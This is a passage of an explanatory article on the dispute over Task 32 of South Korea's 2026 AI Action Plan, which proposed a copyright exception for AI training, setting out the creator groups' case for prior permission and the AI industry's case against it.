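# Korean creator groups' demand for a review of the national AI plan's copyright proposal

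## The AI plan, its copyright item and the January 2026 statement

On 13 January 2026, sixteen South Korean organisations of creators and copyright holders issued a joint statement against Task 32 of the Korea AI Action Plan, the government's draft national plan for artificial intelligence. Task 32 recommended changing the law so that companies could train AI models on copyrighted works without legal uncertainty. The groups called on the government to withdraw the item immediately and review it in full.

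The Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (the Council, which some English-language reports call the National AI Strategy Committee) published the draft on 15 December 2025 and took public comments until 4 January 2026. The statement came nine days after the consultation closed, while the Council was still finalising the plan, which it adopted on 25 February. Two days after the statement, the Council hosted a two-hour open roundtable in Seoul for AI companies and copyright holders, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Industry and Copyright Holders at Odds*.

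A company that trains a model on novels, songs or television scripts has to copy them, and copying normally requires the owner's consent. The central disagreement was whether to relax that requirement for AI training, as the Council wanted, or keep it, as the sixteen groups wanted.

### Who signed and what they asked for

Jin-ho Lee of the technology news site Digital Today listed all sixteen signatories. Sorted by trade, they are:

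- Writing: the Korea Literary Arts Copyright Association, the Writers Association of Korea, the Korea TV Writers Association, the Korea Scenario Writers Association and the Korea Scenario Writers Union
- Music: the Korea Music Copyright Association, the Together Music Copyright Association, the Recording Industry Association of Korea and the Korea Entertainment Producers Association
- Performance: the Korea Music Performers Federation and the Korea Broadcasting Performers' Rights Association
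- Broadcasting: the Korea Broadcasters Association
- Independent production: the Korea Independent PD Association ("PD" is the Korean industry's term for a programme's producer or director)
- Visual art: the Korea Fine Arts Association
- Choreography: the Korea Choreography Copyright Association
- Digital content: the Korea Digital Content Creators Association

The groups' English names vary between reports. For example, Music Business Worldwide's *South Korea's music industry unites to declare 'war' on AI copyright infringement* refers to a Korea Music Performers Association, while Digital Today calls it a Federation. The Music Business Worldwide article is about a separate coalition of six music organisations, all of which also signed the January statement except the Korea Music Content Association.

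The alliance is unusual in that broadcasters and record producers signed the same text as writers and performers, with whom they normally argue over how to divide the income from a programme or a recording. They had some experience of acting together. In May 2025 the vice chairman of the Korea Music Copyright Association read out an earlier joint statement on creators' rights and AI at the broadcasters' hall in Seoul, an event pictured in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't committee faces backlash after 'use first, settle later' AI data training*.

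Nor do the sixteen make up the whole opposition. The Korea Newspaper Association criticised the plan in an opinion of its own. Korea's film organisations were absent in January too, but several of them, including the Directors Guild of Korea and the Korea Film Producers Association, later joined international publishers, record companies and film studios in a letter to the Council, IMPF's *Text and Data Mining (TDM) exception for copyrighted works* (2026). (IMPF is a trade body for independent music publishers and one of the letter's signatories.)

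Press reports differ on how much the groups wanted withdrawn. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Is It Okay to Steal Creative Works for AI?*, they demanded the complete withdrawal of the Action Plan. Park (2026), in the Korea Herald's *South Korean creator, copyright groups oppose 'use first, pay later' stance*, also describes the statement as a rejection of the plan, but reports a demand for "a fundamental policy review". Lee, in Digital Today, reports that the groups wanted Task 32 withdrawn, identifying the task by number and title.

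The narrower version is very probably correct. Every objection that the three reports attribute to the groups is about copyright: damage to a property right, a misreading of foreign law, undue haste and an unworkable opt-out. None applies to the other 97 tasks, which range from data centres to defence, and an association of choreographers had no obvious reason to want those scrapped. The broader version looks like shorthand, since the groups attacked "the AI Action Plan" by name in their statement but discussed only its copyright item.

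Park reported that the groups wanted a framework based on prior permission and fair compensation, and that they said they would keep protesting until the government moved towards one. Withdrawing Task 32 would not have banned AI training.

### The Council and its draft plan

President Lee Jae Myung's government has made AI one of its main economic projects. Its list of 123 national tasks, published in September 2025, includes building an "AI highway" (computing power, networks and data) to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, according to *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향* (김, 2026), a survey of government support for AI. The Council acknowledges in its plan that the United States and China have an overwhelming lead in technology and capital, so in practice Korea is aiming for third place.

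The Council launched on 8 September 2025 to coordinate this effort. It brings together ministries, companies and outside experts, and the President chairs its plenary sessions. Eight subcommittees do much of the detailed work. Private-sector experts from these subcommittees and several task forces wrote the plan's individual tasks.

The Council (국가인공지능전략위원회) drafted the plan quickly. The adopted text, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), records about a hundred meetings in the three months after the Council's launch, an overnight debating session, and a first draft in November. The Council presented the draft to the press on 15 December, at an event marking its first hundred days, and briefed some 330 organisations on it on 30 December.

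The draft contained 98 tasks in twelve areas. The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee Announces AI Action Plan on 100th Day* described plans for data centres built on advanced graphics processors and Korean-made AI chips, compulsory AI education in schools, and the transfer of some public computer systems to private cloud services. It also described a goal of leading the world by 2030 in "physical AI", meaning AI that operates robots, vehicles and other machines. *South Korea council identifies 98 top tasks in national AI action plan* (Yoo, 2025) further reported steps towards a national superintelligence research institute and revisions to privacy and copyright law.

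Copyright was a small part of a very large document. In the adopted version, Task 32 is in a chapter on regulatory reform, directly after a task on loosening the rules for training AI on personal data. This placement suggests that the Council saw both privacy and copyright largely as obstacles between developers and data, though ones that protect people.

The draft also set deadlines for its tasks. "Above all, we must respond quickly," said Lim Mun-yeong, the Council's vice chair, at the December event. For most of the plan, a deadline of a few months only made a ministry busier, but Task 32 required rewriting a contested part of property law on the same schedule.

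The Council can only recommend changes to the law. Ministries draft the bills, and the National Assembly decides whether to pass them. But the Council's recommendations are influential because the President chairs the plenary that approves them. Korea JoongAng Daily judged that once the plenary had finalised the plan, ministries would probably pursue the copyright proposal unchanged. This helps to explain why sixteen organisations opposed the proposal while it was still a draft. The weeks before adoption were their best chance to change the instructions ministries would work from.

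### Why training raises a copyright question

Copyright gives a work's author, or whoever has acquired the rights, control over particular acts, such as copying, broadcasting or adapting the work. It protects how an author expresses something and leaves the underlying facts and ideas free for anyone to use. For example, copyright controls copying a novel but not reading it to learn how novels work.

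AI developers copy material both when they collect it and when they process it for training. They use a program called a crawler to download web pages, or have staff scan books and extract the sound from recordings, and store the files on their servers. Software then removes duplicates and irrelevant matter and converts the rest into numbers. For a language model, it cuts the text into short pieces and gives each a numerical code. During training, the model repeatedly predicts missing or upcoming pieces, and after each round an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) to improve the predictions. The finished model consists of these parameters rather than a library of files, although it can sometimes reproduce passages from its training material.

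Neither side seriously disputes this description. *研析 CISAC與音樂著作權集管團體就生成式 AI發布之聲明及指引* (沈, 2025), an article in the journal of Taiwan's intellectual property office, reports that music rights holders in several countries say training involves reproducing works and creators should receive a licence fee or compensation for it. The technology industry body CCIA (2024) told the Korea Copyright Commission that developers often convert input data into a usable format or copy it temporarily. CCIA argued that the law permits this because the purpose is to extract unprotected facts and patterns and the public never sees the copies. The two sides disagree about whether the law excuses the copying and whether it should.

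Lawyers usually discuss the problem as one of text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large bodies of material. *생성형 AI 저작권과 이중구조 보상 모델* (염, 2026) links the worldwide TDM debate to complaints that developers had trained language models on huge numbers of web documents without permission. Models that handle images, music and video raise the same issue, which is why the signatories include painters and choreographers as well as novelists.

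### Exceptions, licences and opt-outs

A copyright exception allows some kinds of copying without the owner's consent. Legislators can limit an exception to a named activity, such as automated analysis in the case of a text and data mining (TDM) exception. Japan's TDM exception lets developers use works without permission or payment as long as they do not unreasonably harm the copyright holder's interests.

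Legislators can also leave an exception open-ended, as Korea did with fair use. Article 35-5 of the Copyright Act, added in December 2011, permits uses that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and do not unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests, as quoted in Shin & Kim's *「생성형 인공지능의 저작물 학습에 대한 저작권법상 “공정이용” 안내서」 발간* (2026). The article does not list approved activities, so a court has to decide each disputed case by weighing several factors. A developer can look up in advance whether a TDM exception covers its copying, but under fair use it has to predict how a court would rule.

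The law can let someone use a work without the owner's permission and still require them to pay for it afterwards, at a rate the owner has not individually agreed to. Korean law already does this in limited cases, including for educational materials. "Use first, compensate later", the phrase at the centre of the Korean dispute, means extending that arrangement to AI training.

Under a licence, by contrast, the owner gives permission, generally in a contract that specifies the works, the permitted uses, the duration and the price. The owner can hold out for more money or refuse altogether, and much of a licence's value to creators comes from that power to refuse. In their letter to the Council, IMPF and the other signatories distinguished direct licences, which one owner negotiates with one user, from collective licences.

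Collective licences exist because negotiating with each rights holder is impractical for a user who needs very many works, such as a radio station. Songwriters therefore entrust their rights to a collective management organisation, which licenses the whole catalogue, collects the fees and divides them among its members. Examples include GEMA in Germany, ASCAP in the United States and PRS in Britain. In Korea, where such bodies are usually called trust management organisations, the Korea Music Copyright Association does this work. It was one of the most prominent signatories of the January statement. A collective management organisation can offer an AI developer a single contract covering many works, but it cannot license works outside its catalogue, which include most of what people post on the web.

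Under an opt-out rule, a developer may use a copyrighted work unless the owner has refused, whereas ordinary copyright rules do not treat an owner's silence as permission. The refusal must often be in a form that software can read, such as an entry in a website's settings file listing the pages crawlers should skip. An opt-out generally accompanies a copyright exception that allows the use of all works of a certain kind, and it lets individual owners remove theirs.

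### The wording of Task 32

The title of Task 32, as Lee reported it, includes both the use of copyrighted works for AI "training and evaluation" and the "revitalisation of the distribution ecosystem". "Evaluation" means testing models, and the "distribution ecosystem" is a market in which rights holders would sell their works as training data. The Council was therefore proposing both freer use of copyrighted works and more trade in them, and nearly all the criticism was of the freer use.

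*South Korea AI copyright plan sparks creator backlash* (Salivio, 2026) gives an English version of the most contested passage, which refers to "explicit exceptions under the Copyright Act" so that developers can use works without legal uncertainty when they collect and analyse data available on the web. A closely matching sentence is in the adopted Korean text from the Council (국가인공지능전략위원회), in the explanatory part of Task 32, before the instructions to ministries. In that part, such an exception is described as desirable and paired with technical and legal measures to protect creators.

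English-language reports conflict on the instructions. Lee reported two assignments. The Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism (the Culture Ministry), which is responsible for the Copyright Act, was to prepare a revision of that Act by the second quarter of 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the Science Ministry) was to prepare either a revision of the AI Basic Act, Korea's general law on AI, or a bill for a special AI law. Park reported that the Culture Ministry was to prepare the AI Basic Act amendments or the special law by the second quarter, working with other ministries. The Asia Business Daily named no ministry and applied the second-quarter deadline to both the Copyright Act and the AI Basic Act.

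Lee's version is the most convincing. Korea JoongAng Daily independently reported the same assignment and deadline for the Culture Ministry two weeks before the joint statement. Lee's division of work also fits the two ministries' ordinary responsibilities and matches the Korean text that the Council adopted in February. That text assigns the Copyright Act to the Culture Ministry and the AI Basic Act or special law to the Science Ministry, though with later dates for submitting bills. The Korea Herald account seems to have combined two recommendations. The December deadline for the Science Ministry's half remains uncertain, because the Korea Herald and the Asia Business Daily both put the AI Basic Act amendments in the second quarter, while Lee gave no date for them.

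The Council recommended amendments to the AI Basic Act before the law took effect on 22 January 2026.

Baek Eun-ok, a computer scientist at Hanyang University who heads the Council's data subcommittee, told Korea JoongAng Daily that legal uncertainty was leading AI developers not to use data at all. Baek said the idea behind Task 32 was to move from "permission first, use later" to "use first, settle later". The newspaper reported that the Council had in mind both publicly available web data whose owners are hard to identify and work with a known owner who had not explicitly opted out.

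The second category matters far more to the sixteen groups than the first. Nobody can easily negotiate with the unknown author of an old forum post, and a rule limited to such material would have had little effect on the signatories' members. The second category covers work by songwriters and screenwriters who can be identified and contacted. Under the proposal as Baek and the newspaper described it, a developer could train on their work without asking unless they had already refused.

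The proposal was vaguer about payment than about permission. Baek promised "a system that ensures fair compensation for creators", but the passage on "explicit exceptions" concerns only permission, and an exception can come with or without a duty to pay. According to Park's report of the joint statement, the groups warned that companies would in practice use works without paying, and that once unpaid or cheap use became normal, meaningful compensation might be impossible to restore.

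## The creators' case for permission before use

### The four reasons

According to Lee, the sixteen groups gave four reasons for opposing Task 32. They argued first that it infringed a private property right by stretching fair use much too far for the sake of private companies' profits. They accepted that the Copyright Act has to balance creators' rights against other people's use of their works, but said the law works by encouraging people to create in return for fair compensation. The Asia Business Daily's *Will Creators Be Sacrificed for AI G3?* quotes harsher passages, in which the groups accuse the state of expropriating individuals for the benefit of corporations.

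The creators' case assumes that an exception to copyright needs a public purpose, and that a company's profit does not count as one. Korean law fits this premise fairly well, since it has so far allowed payment after use only for special purposes such as teaching. Choi Sung-jai, a law professor at Sejong University, more cautiously told Korea JoongAng Daily that society would first have to agree that developing AI has a public value comparable to education. Anyone who thinks a strong domestic AI industry is itself a public good, as the Council evidently does, will reject the premise.

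Even if the premise is right, it supports payment more directly than permission. If copyright exists so that creators receive fair compensation, a rule that guaranteed fair payment without requiring permission would seem to serve that purpose. The Korea Newspaper Association, which did not sign the statement, made an argument that supports permission directly. According to Park, it held that copyright is based on the owner's ability to decide in advance whether anyone may use a work. On that view, a developer that trains on a work without asking has already wronged the owner, however much it pays later.

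The groups also accused the government of "deceiving creators by putting forward global trends". They said other countries are moving towards requiring permission for AI training and more openness about training data, and that the government had presented a few exceptional cases as the norm. Their argument depends on recent changes mattering more than the exceptions already in force, which commercial developers can use in both the European Union and Japan. The Asia Business Daily, arguing on the creators' side, pointed to the EU's disclosure duties for AI developers and to Japanese guidance from 2024 against training that unfairly harms creators. The two sides can disagree about the trend even if both describe the laws accurately.

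The groups also objected to the haste. The Culture Ministry was preparing guidelines on when AI training counts as fair use, and critics had already said that these protected creators too little. The groups complained that the government now wanted to go further and legislate an immunity within a few months, and said this policy represented only the interests of AI companies. ("Immunity" was their word; the Council wrote of "explicit exceptions".) They assumed that lawmakers should see how the existing law works in practice before changing it.

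The Council had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same guidelines. Hugh Stephens reports in *Korea's AI Action Plan*, a commentary sympathetic to rights holders, that the Council mentioned the guidelines in its draft plan but considered them unlikely to remove all uncertainty. The timing favours the groups, because the Council judged the guidelines insufficient before any company or court could try out the finished version. The ministry published them on 26 February 2026, as the Asia Business Daily's *AI News-Summary Services That Swallow Entire Articles Deemed 'Illegal'* reported. The Council had adopted its plan the day before.

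The groups' last reason was that an opt-out would put some creators at a disadvantage. Some have neither money nor technical skill, and the groups said that making a machine-readable refusal a condition of protection would effectively force them to give up their rights. This assumes that whoever wants to use a work should be responsible for finding out whether they may. The strength of the objection in practice depends on how cheap and reliable refusal can become. It is strongest for creators such as poets whose work appears on other people's websites, because they cannot edit those sites' settings files. It is weaker for broadcasters, who signed the same statement, because they run their own websites and can pay engineers to block crawlers.

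### Why the groups distrust payment afterwards

In December 2025 a representative of the Korea Music Copyright Association (KOMCA) told Korea JoongAng Daily that creators' bargaining power would weaken if the law framed payments as "compensation" rather than usage fees. Of the two, only a usage fee leaves the owner free to refuse use of the work.

Suppose a developer wants a catalogue of song lyrics. If the law requires permission and the talks fail, the developer has to do without the lyrics or risk a lawsuit, so it has a reason to raise its offer. If an exception lets it use the lyrics without paying, it loses nothing when talks fail. Under a "use first, compensate later" rule, it can train on the lyrics anyway and pay whatever rate the law provides. It then has little reason to agree to a higher price, so the legal rate becomes a ceiling on private deals.

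The sixteen groups warned in January that free use in the name of fair use would make companies less willing to negotiate and paralyse the market. In their letter to the Council four months later, IMPF and the other signatories wrote that any AI platform relying on an exception would have an incentive not to negotiate. Stephens argues that even discussing an exception relieves the pressure on developers to pay.

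I would accept this argument for works that anyone can copy from the open web.

The argument that an exception would weaken creators' bargaining position is weaker for material that developers cannot get without the owner's help. The letter's signatories say that developers buy licences partly to avoid liability and partly to obtain works that are not freely available online. An exception would remove the fear of liability, but a developer would still have to pay a broadcaster for unaired footage. A lyricist whose words are widely available online would lose far more leverage than a broadcaster with a private archive.

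The groups also warned that nobody could restore proper payment once free or cheap use had become normal, which is harder to assess. Companies could plausibly build their budgets around free material and lobby to keep it, and cheap early deals could lower the price of later ones. But Japan offers some evidence against this. The Asia Business Daily described it as a former "machine learning paradise" that had since moved towards tighter regulation. If that is right, governments can tighten a permissive rule, although issuing stricter guidance is much easier than making developers pay for models they have already trained.

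### From disclosure to prior permission

In August 2023 the Korea Online Newspaper Association announced that it opposed any TDM exception and wanted fair compensation for news used in AI training, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Unauthorized Use of News by AI Constitutes Copyright Infringement*.

In February 2025 the Korea Newspaper Association sent its own proposed amendments to the National Assembly and the government, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Legal Amendment Proposals Submitted for the Generative AI Era*. One would have required AI companies to disclose their training data. Others would have added news to the Copyright Act's list of examples of protected works and deleted the clause that denies protection to reports merely conveying facts. The publishers were therefore seeking somewhat more protection, as well as defending what they already had.

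They also had Naver, the Korean internet company, in mind. In April 2025 the association complained to the Fair Trade Commission that Naver had used news unfairly to train its AI. The broadcasters KBS, MBC and SBS sued Naver over the training of its HyperCLOVA models on their news articles. Naver argued that it had acted within existing content agreements, according to the OECD's *Korean Broadcasters Sue Naver Over Alleged Unauthorized AI Training on News Content* (2025). So a contract between the two sides may not settle whether the owner has agreed to training.

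In May 2025 the songwriters' group KOMCA endorsed a speech to British parliamentarians by Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, who is president of CISAC, a worldwide confederation of collective management organisations. 강 reported for the Korean outlet My Daily that Ulvaeus called for transparency in AI training and for creators to keep the right to license their works directly. Ulvaeus also said that AI could be the most positive change the creative industries had ever faced, provided that developers formed lawful partnerships with creators.

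Days later, on 14 May, fifteen organisations from literature, broadcasting, film, music, fine arts and photography issued the joint statement that KOMCA's vice chairman read out at the broadcasters' hall. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Creator Organizations Urge Establishment of Compensation System for AI Training*, they recognised that the advance of AI was inevitable and a key factor in national competitiveness. They wanted a fair compensation system, and they wanted the AI Basic Act, which had no provisions on training data, to require developers to disclose that data and comply with copyright law.

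Their main grievance was that creators could not find out what had happened to their work. The organisations said that major Korean AI companies were refusing to disclose their training data, calling it a trade secret, and that a creator who sued a large company bore a heavy burden of proof. A novelist who cannot show that a developer copied a book cannot enforce any requirement for permission or payment.

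The organisations requested a "compensation system" seven months before the Council's Baek Eun-ok promised creators fair compensation in defence of use first, compensate later. They had put payment and disclosure at the front of their demands, but they had also complained in May about unauthorised use and had never offered to give up their right to refuse, so it would be unfair to say that the Council gave them what they had asked for. The sixteen groups made prior permission just as prominent only after the Council had offered payment without it.

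At a National Assembly seminar in July 2025, organised by the Korea Broadcasters Association and the Pan-Creators Policy Council, a Sejong University professor had already argued that developers must obtain permission for the works they train on. The Asia Business Daily's *AI's Unauthorized Use of Creative Works* names the speaker as Choi Seungjae, very probably the Choi who later spoke to Korea JoongAng Daily. The seminar's host, the lawmaker Park Suhyeon, had introduced a bill in June that would require both efforts to disclose training data and a procedure for rights holders to check whether developers had used their work.

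### The January meeting and the May 2026 letter

By the time the Council published its draft, newspapers and creators' groups had separately reached similar positions. According to The Asia Business Daily, the Korea Newspaper Association told the Council that training without prior permission was "a clear infringement of rights", and that taking news for free or for a minimal fee was "free-riding".

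The Council's roundtable on 15 January 2026 brought together ten organisations of creators, copyright managers and AI companies, according to MLex's *South Korea AI council discusses AI-related copyright issues with stakeholders* (2026). Four speakers from the rights holders' side appear in The Asia Business Daily's account:

- Shin Hansoo of the Korea Newspaper Association called data the private property of copyright holders and asked the government to treat their protection as seriously as technological development.
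- Kim Siyul of the Korean Publishers Association said that discussions of fair use had not taken enough account of copyright holders' opinions. Kim wanted proper payment for data and more trade in it.
- Jung Jaehong of the Korea TV Writers Association (the newspaper calls it the Korea Broadcasting Writers Association) compared fair use to a pretext for using "assets stored in my own vault". Jung said that copyright holders would inevitably suffer if the government applied fair use without clear legislation.
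- Song Youngwoong of the Korea Broadcasting Performers' Rights Association said that if the government did introduce a TDM exception, it would have to balance the legislation with copyright holders' interests.

The writers' and performers' associations had signed the joint statement two days earlier. At the meeting, the newspaper and publishing bodies, which had not signed it, brought much the same complaint to the Council.

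On 26 February, six music organisations launched a coalition whose first demand was a ban on AI training without the creator's consent, Music Business Worldwide reported. The coalition also demanded transparency about how AI generates music and clear standards for telling human works from AI output. It included KOMCA and the Together Music Copyright Association, historically rivals, and planned to negotiate as a single body. This would partly answer the complaint that developers cannot ask thousands of songwriters one by one.

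The widest alliance formed on 14 May 2026, a year to the day after the fifteen groups' statement, when nineteen organisations wrote to Lim Mun-yeong, the Council's vice chair, and to the office of Kim Dong-ah, a member of the National Assembly. Eleven of the signatories appear to be Korean. They came mostly from film and television and included directors, producers, film distributors, independent animators and a film workers' union. The other eight were international or foreign bodies, including the International Publishers Association, the record industry's federation IFPI and the Motion Picture Association, which represents major American studios. The letter therefore represented international industry groups as well as Korean creators. Its contact person worked for the Motion Picture Association's Korean office, which suggests that the association coordinated it.

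In the letter, IMPF and the other signatories asked the government not to introduce exceptions and to let voluntary licensing develop. They said at least two significant cases against AI developers were under way and Korea should wait for the results. They also argued that a broad commercial exception without effective and easy protections for owners would very probably break Korea's treaty obligations. The relevant rule, the three-step test, allows exceptions only in certain special cases. Like Korea's own fair use article, it also protects a work's normal exploitation and its author's legitimate interests.

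The signatories opened by citing the size of Korea's content industry, which was worth about US$42.9 billion in 2024 and had exports of about US$13 billion in 2023. Those figures indicate how much Korea could lose if the industry were seriously damaged, but they are not evidence that an exception would do so.

Book publishers renewed their campaign in the autumn. 천 (2026) reported in *AI 학습 자료와 저작권 논란* that Kyobo, a large bookseller, had received requests from companies in the United States, Britain and elsewhere to buy single copies of many Korean titles. Kyobo suspected the books were for AI training and refused. The Korean Publishers Association began investigating such orders, and in October another publishers' body started collecting signatures for an appeal for fair compensation.

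Twenty-one books by Korean authors, including Han Kang, were on the list of works covered by the American AI company Anthropic's US$1.5 billion settlement over pirated copies. The Literature Translation Institute of Korea then informed the authors. The copying was revealed only through a lawsuit in another country, which supports the fifteen groups' claim that creators cannot find out when their work has been copied.

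### How far the camp agrees

The organisations agree that developers should not take work without paying and that creators need to know what developers have used. They agree much less about exceptions. The letter's signatories oppose any new exception, and the Korea Online Newspaper Association had taken the same position on TDM in 2023. Song, speaking for the broadcasting performers, was willing to discuss the terms of one. This was conditional acceptance at most, and the performers' association had just signed a demand to withdraw Task 32. Still, a government seeking a compromise could build on Song's answer, whereas the letter leaves no room to negotiate the terms of an exception.

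A less obvious disagreement concerns fair use. Jung feared that without clear legislation, fair use would become a licence to take writers' work. The letter's signatories called existing law, including fair use, adequate for AI development and asked the government not to change it. Stephens similarly asks why a developer that can show its training is fair would need another exception.

In accepting fair use, the letter's signatories concede that a court may sometimes excuse training without permission, but they reject a rule that would excuse it in advance. A developer relying on fair use risks losing in court, which gives it a reason to buy a licence. The Council regarded legal uncertainty as a defect to repair, but it also gives rights holders bargaining power. They therefore have an interest in keeping some uncertainty, even though the signatories also say that licensing needs a clear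 legal framework.

Broadcasters have mixed interests of another kind, because they own large archives to sell and also want to use AI in making programmes. On 20 January, a week after the joint statement, the heads of KBS, MBC, SBS and the educational broadcaster EBS had lunch with the Council. According to the Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee and Broadcasting Association Forge Cooperation*, their association supported the goal of making Korea one of the top three AI powers. It asked for AI models specialised for Korean media and for a "reasonable distribution and transaction structure" for broadcasters' content as training data. An individual screenwriter has much less to gain from such a deal. The meeting does not show that the broadcasters changed their position, and asking for an orderly market is compatible with demanding permission.

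### Music creators' own use of AI

KOMCA presented a survey of 572 members at a public hearing in Seoul on 30 November 2026. *KOMCA seeks rules for AI music* (Park, 2026) reports that 46.9% had already used AI in making music and another 26.3% intended to. If the respondents are even roughly typical, a general dislike of AI among songwriters cannot explain the opposition to Task 32.

However, the survey does not directly measure members' views on Task 32. The reported questions concern which songs members should be able to register with KOMCA, and so collect royalties on, not whether a developer should need permission to train. The 73% could include any mixture of songwriters who want AI developers to pay for the songs in their training data, even if they use the tools every day, and songwriters who would prefer a better tool and care little about permission.

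KOMCA had practical reasons for asking about registration. In 2025 it began requiring members to guarantee that they had not used AI in songs they registered. It later adopted rules for registering AI-assisted music and then withdrew them, according to Pyo (2026) in *AI music is already charting. Korea is slow to respond*. Meanwhile, "Forest of the Heart", a song with human lyrics and a melody and vocals from the AI music generator Suno, reached number 89 on the Top 100 chart of Melon, a Korean streaming service. At the time of the survey, KOMCA was withholding registration from songs that members declared they had made with AI, according to 고 (2026) in *AI 노래, 하루 9만 곡 쏟아진다… 창작자 73% “AI 썼거나 쓸 것”*.

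About 82% of respondents wanted standards soon for registering AI music, according to 이데일리's *머무르 돌풍 속 음저협 공청회…창작자 82% "AI 음악 등록 기준 시급"* (2026). In Park's more detailed account, 59.3% would register works that people had written and composed with AI as an auxiliary tool, 23.3% would register even fully AI-generated music, and 28.5% would register no AI-assisted music at all. Members could evidently choose more than one answer, since these figures add up to more than 100%. About 86% wanted penalties for passing off AI-generated works as human ones.

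The sample also limits what the survey can show. The respondents were roughly 2% of KOMCA's membership of about 30,000, and members with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. The survey covered songwriters and composers, while the sixteen groups also represent novelists, painters, actors and choreographers, who may use AI quite differently.

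## The AI industry's case for training without prior permission

The sixteen groups started from an owner's right to refuse, but AI companies argue that asking permission first can be impractical. A model needs an enormous amount of text, images or sound, and a small firm may have no realistic way to ask every owner. Three industry bodies made this case to the Council at its roundtable on 15 January 2026.

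### What the industry bodies asked for

Park Yeonjeong of the Korea Artificial Intelligence and Software Industry Association told the meeting that this was a "golden time" that would decide whether Korea led in AI or became a subordinate nation, The Asia Business Daily reported. Park said small and medium-sized firms could not realistically obtain permission for each work. Choi Jiyoung of the Korea Startup Forum wanted a compromise soon. Choi pointed to Japan, whose government was moving quickly on AI policy, and warned that Korea could lose control of its own industry if it focused too much on copyright disputes.

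Cho Younggi of the Korea Internet Corporations Association doubted that payment would work. If the government drew up a framework for calculating compensation, Cho said, "I don't think there will be anyone who agrees to it". Start-ups with little money would also struggle with the procedures.

Cho's remark is awkward for the Council as well as for creators. Under "use first, compensate later", the law can impose a rate without anybody's agreement, but a rate that both sides reject can lead to years of dispute. A start-up that cannot handle the paperwork of asking permission may also be unable to handle the paperwork of reporting and paying afterwards. If Cho is right, the Council's compromise is much less appealing, and the remaining options are free use or a scheme that another body administers.

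The Inno-Biz Association represents innovative small and medium-sized firms, many of them in manufacturing. It had already backed a bill on AI use by small firms that included a TDM exception, in a statement of 3 November 2025 reported in the Asia Business Daily's *Inno-Biz Association*. It argued that fair use alone could not remove the legal uncertainty, and that small firms should benefit first because they face higher initial costs and greater legal risks than large corporations. It also wanted training and technical support, guidelines on which data firms may use, and a consultative body of creators, industry and government.

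The association's main example involves data that copyright does not generally protect. It said that without a TDM exception, factories would find it difficult to use sensor data such as temperature, vibration and power patterns, but individual readings of that kind are facts. If a contract or trade secret prevents a factory from using the data, a copyright exception would not change that. An exception could help a manufacturer that wants to train AI on other companies' manuals or technical articles.

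The industry's arguments are stronger together. For example, a start-up with a dozen staff that wanted to train a Korean-language model could not contact the owners of millions of web pages, or be sure that a court would call the copying fair use. An investor who saw a possible lawsuit would put the money elsewhere. Meanwhile, foreign companies have trained on the same pages, and a Japanese competitor can point to a statute that permits the copying. By the time Korean courts decide whether such copying is fair use, Korean businesses may be paying to use foreign models.

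The industry's case combines three arguments that support different policies. If training does not exploit what copyright protects, developers should be able to train for free. If the problem is the time and expense of asking for permission, a collective licence would remove most of it and still pay creators. If Korea needs its own models for national reasons, the state has grounds to subsidise them, and it is not obvious why songwriters should bear the cost.

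### Whether training exploits a work's expression

Legal scholars and technology companies make the first argument more often than start-ups do. Kim Yun-myeong's *TDM과 기계학습은 공정이용인가?* ("Are TDM and Machine Learning Fair Use?", 2023) sets out a Korean version. Kim argues that copyright concerns people's enjoyment of expression, whereas a training program only measures features of a text, so copying for training is "non-expressive" and will probably count as fair use.

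The closest Korean precedent Kim cites is a 2006 Supreme Court decision on image search. The court found that a search site did not infringe copyright by displaying thumbnails of other people's pictures, partly because the thumbnails served the public by giving users more complete information. Kim compares training to this kind of search because both involve crawling the web, analysing what the crawler finds and indexing the results. Kim also argues that training does not replace the original work in its market, and that people who post works online have rarely had a market for training data in mind.

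CCIA similarly told the Korea Copyright Commission that training is a highly transformative use and that the copies made for it do not substitute for the originals. In September 2026, Naver told the court hearing the broadcasters' lawsuit that its training complied with both fair-use principles and its content-sharing contracts (Yoo, 2026, *Naver maintains contracts shield it from broadcasters' AI copyright claims*). A developer that had no contract with the broadcasters could not use the contractual defence.

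The comparison with image search works well for some models and poorly for others. A thumbnail helps people find the original picture, while a generated illustration may replace it. Kim quotes another legal scholar, Jeong Sang-jo, who wrote in 2020 that speech-recognition systems operate in a different market from the works they learn from, but conceded that AI producing music, pictures, novels or news may compete with people in the same market. Kim answers that a few such cases do not cancel the public interest in obtaining training data. This argument was easier to defend in May 2023, before a song made with Suno entered the Melon chart.

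*인공지능 학습 맥락에서의 TDM 면책과 공정이용에 관한 소고*, a Korean law article on text and data mining (TDM) exceptions and fair use, gives creators a further reply. It accepts that a trained model contains statistical information rather than stored copies, but argues that this endangers rights holders, because rights problems in the data are very difficult to correct after training and an owner may be unable to link a model's output to any particular work. The article also warns of "data laundering", in which a dataset assembled under an exception for non-commercial research breaks the connection between works and their owners. It holds that generative AI does more than extract patterns and discover knowledge.

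American courts have not treated AI training as a complete defence to copyright claims. In December 2026 ZDNet Korea reported that a US AI company had failed to get a rehearing after losing a copyright case. The ruling against it indicated that training can infringe copyright if it damages the market for existing works and helps build a competing service.

The first argument is persuasive for a model that transcribes speech or sorts documents, but much less so for one whose songs are sold to people who used to buy them from songwriters. Even Kim doubted that platforms should keep all the profit from works they had used without permission, and wanted them to disclose some of their data. The Council did not rely on this argument either. It promised creators compensation, which it would have had little reason to do if training took nothing that belonged to them.

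### When permission costs more than it is worth

The second argument can be true even if training does use protected expression. To license a blog post, a developer has to find the writer, agree terms and keep a record, which takes about as much work for a trivial post as for a valuable one. CCIA noted that a single item usually has only a limited effect on a large model. The post may therefore be worth much less to the developer than the cost of arranging a license, so there is no deal even if the writer would gladly have agreed.

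Kim Yun-myeong made Park Yeonjeong's point about small firms more sharply in a footnote, writing that if training without permission were infringement, perhaps only internet companies able to obtain big data would survive. A rule that protects authors from large companies could thus make it harder for new firms to compete with those companies.

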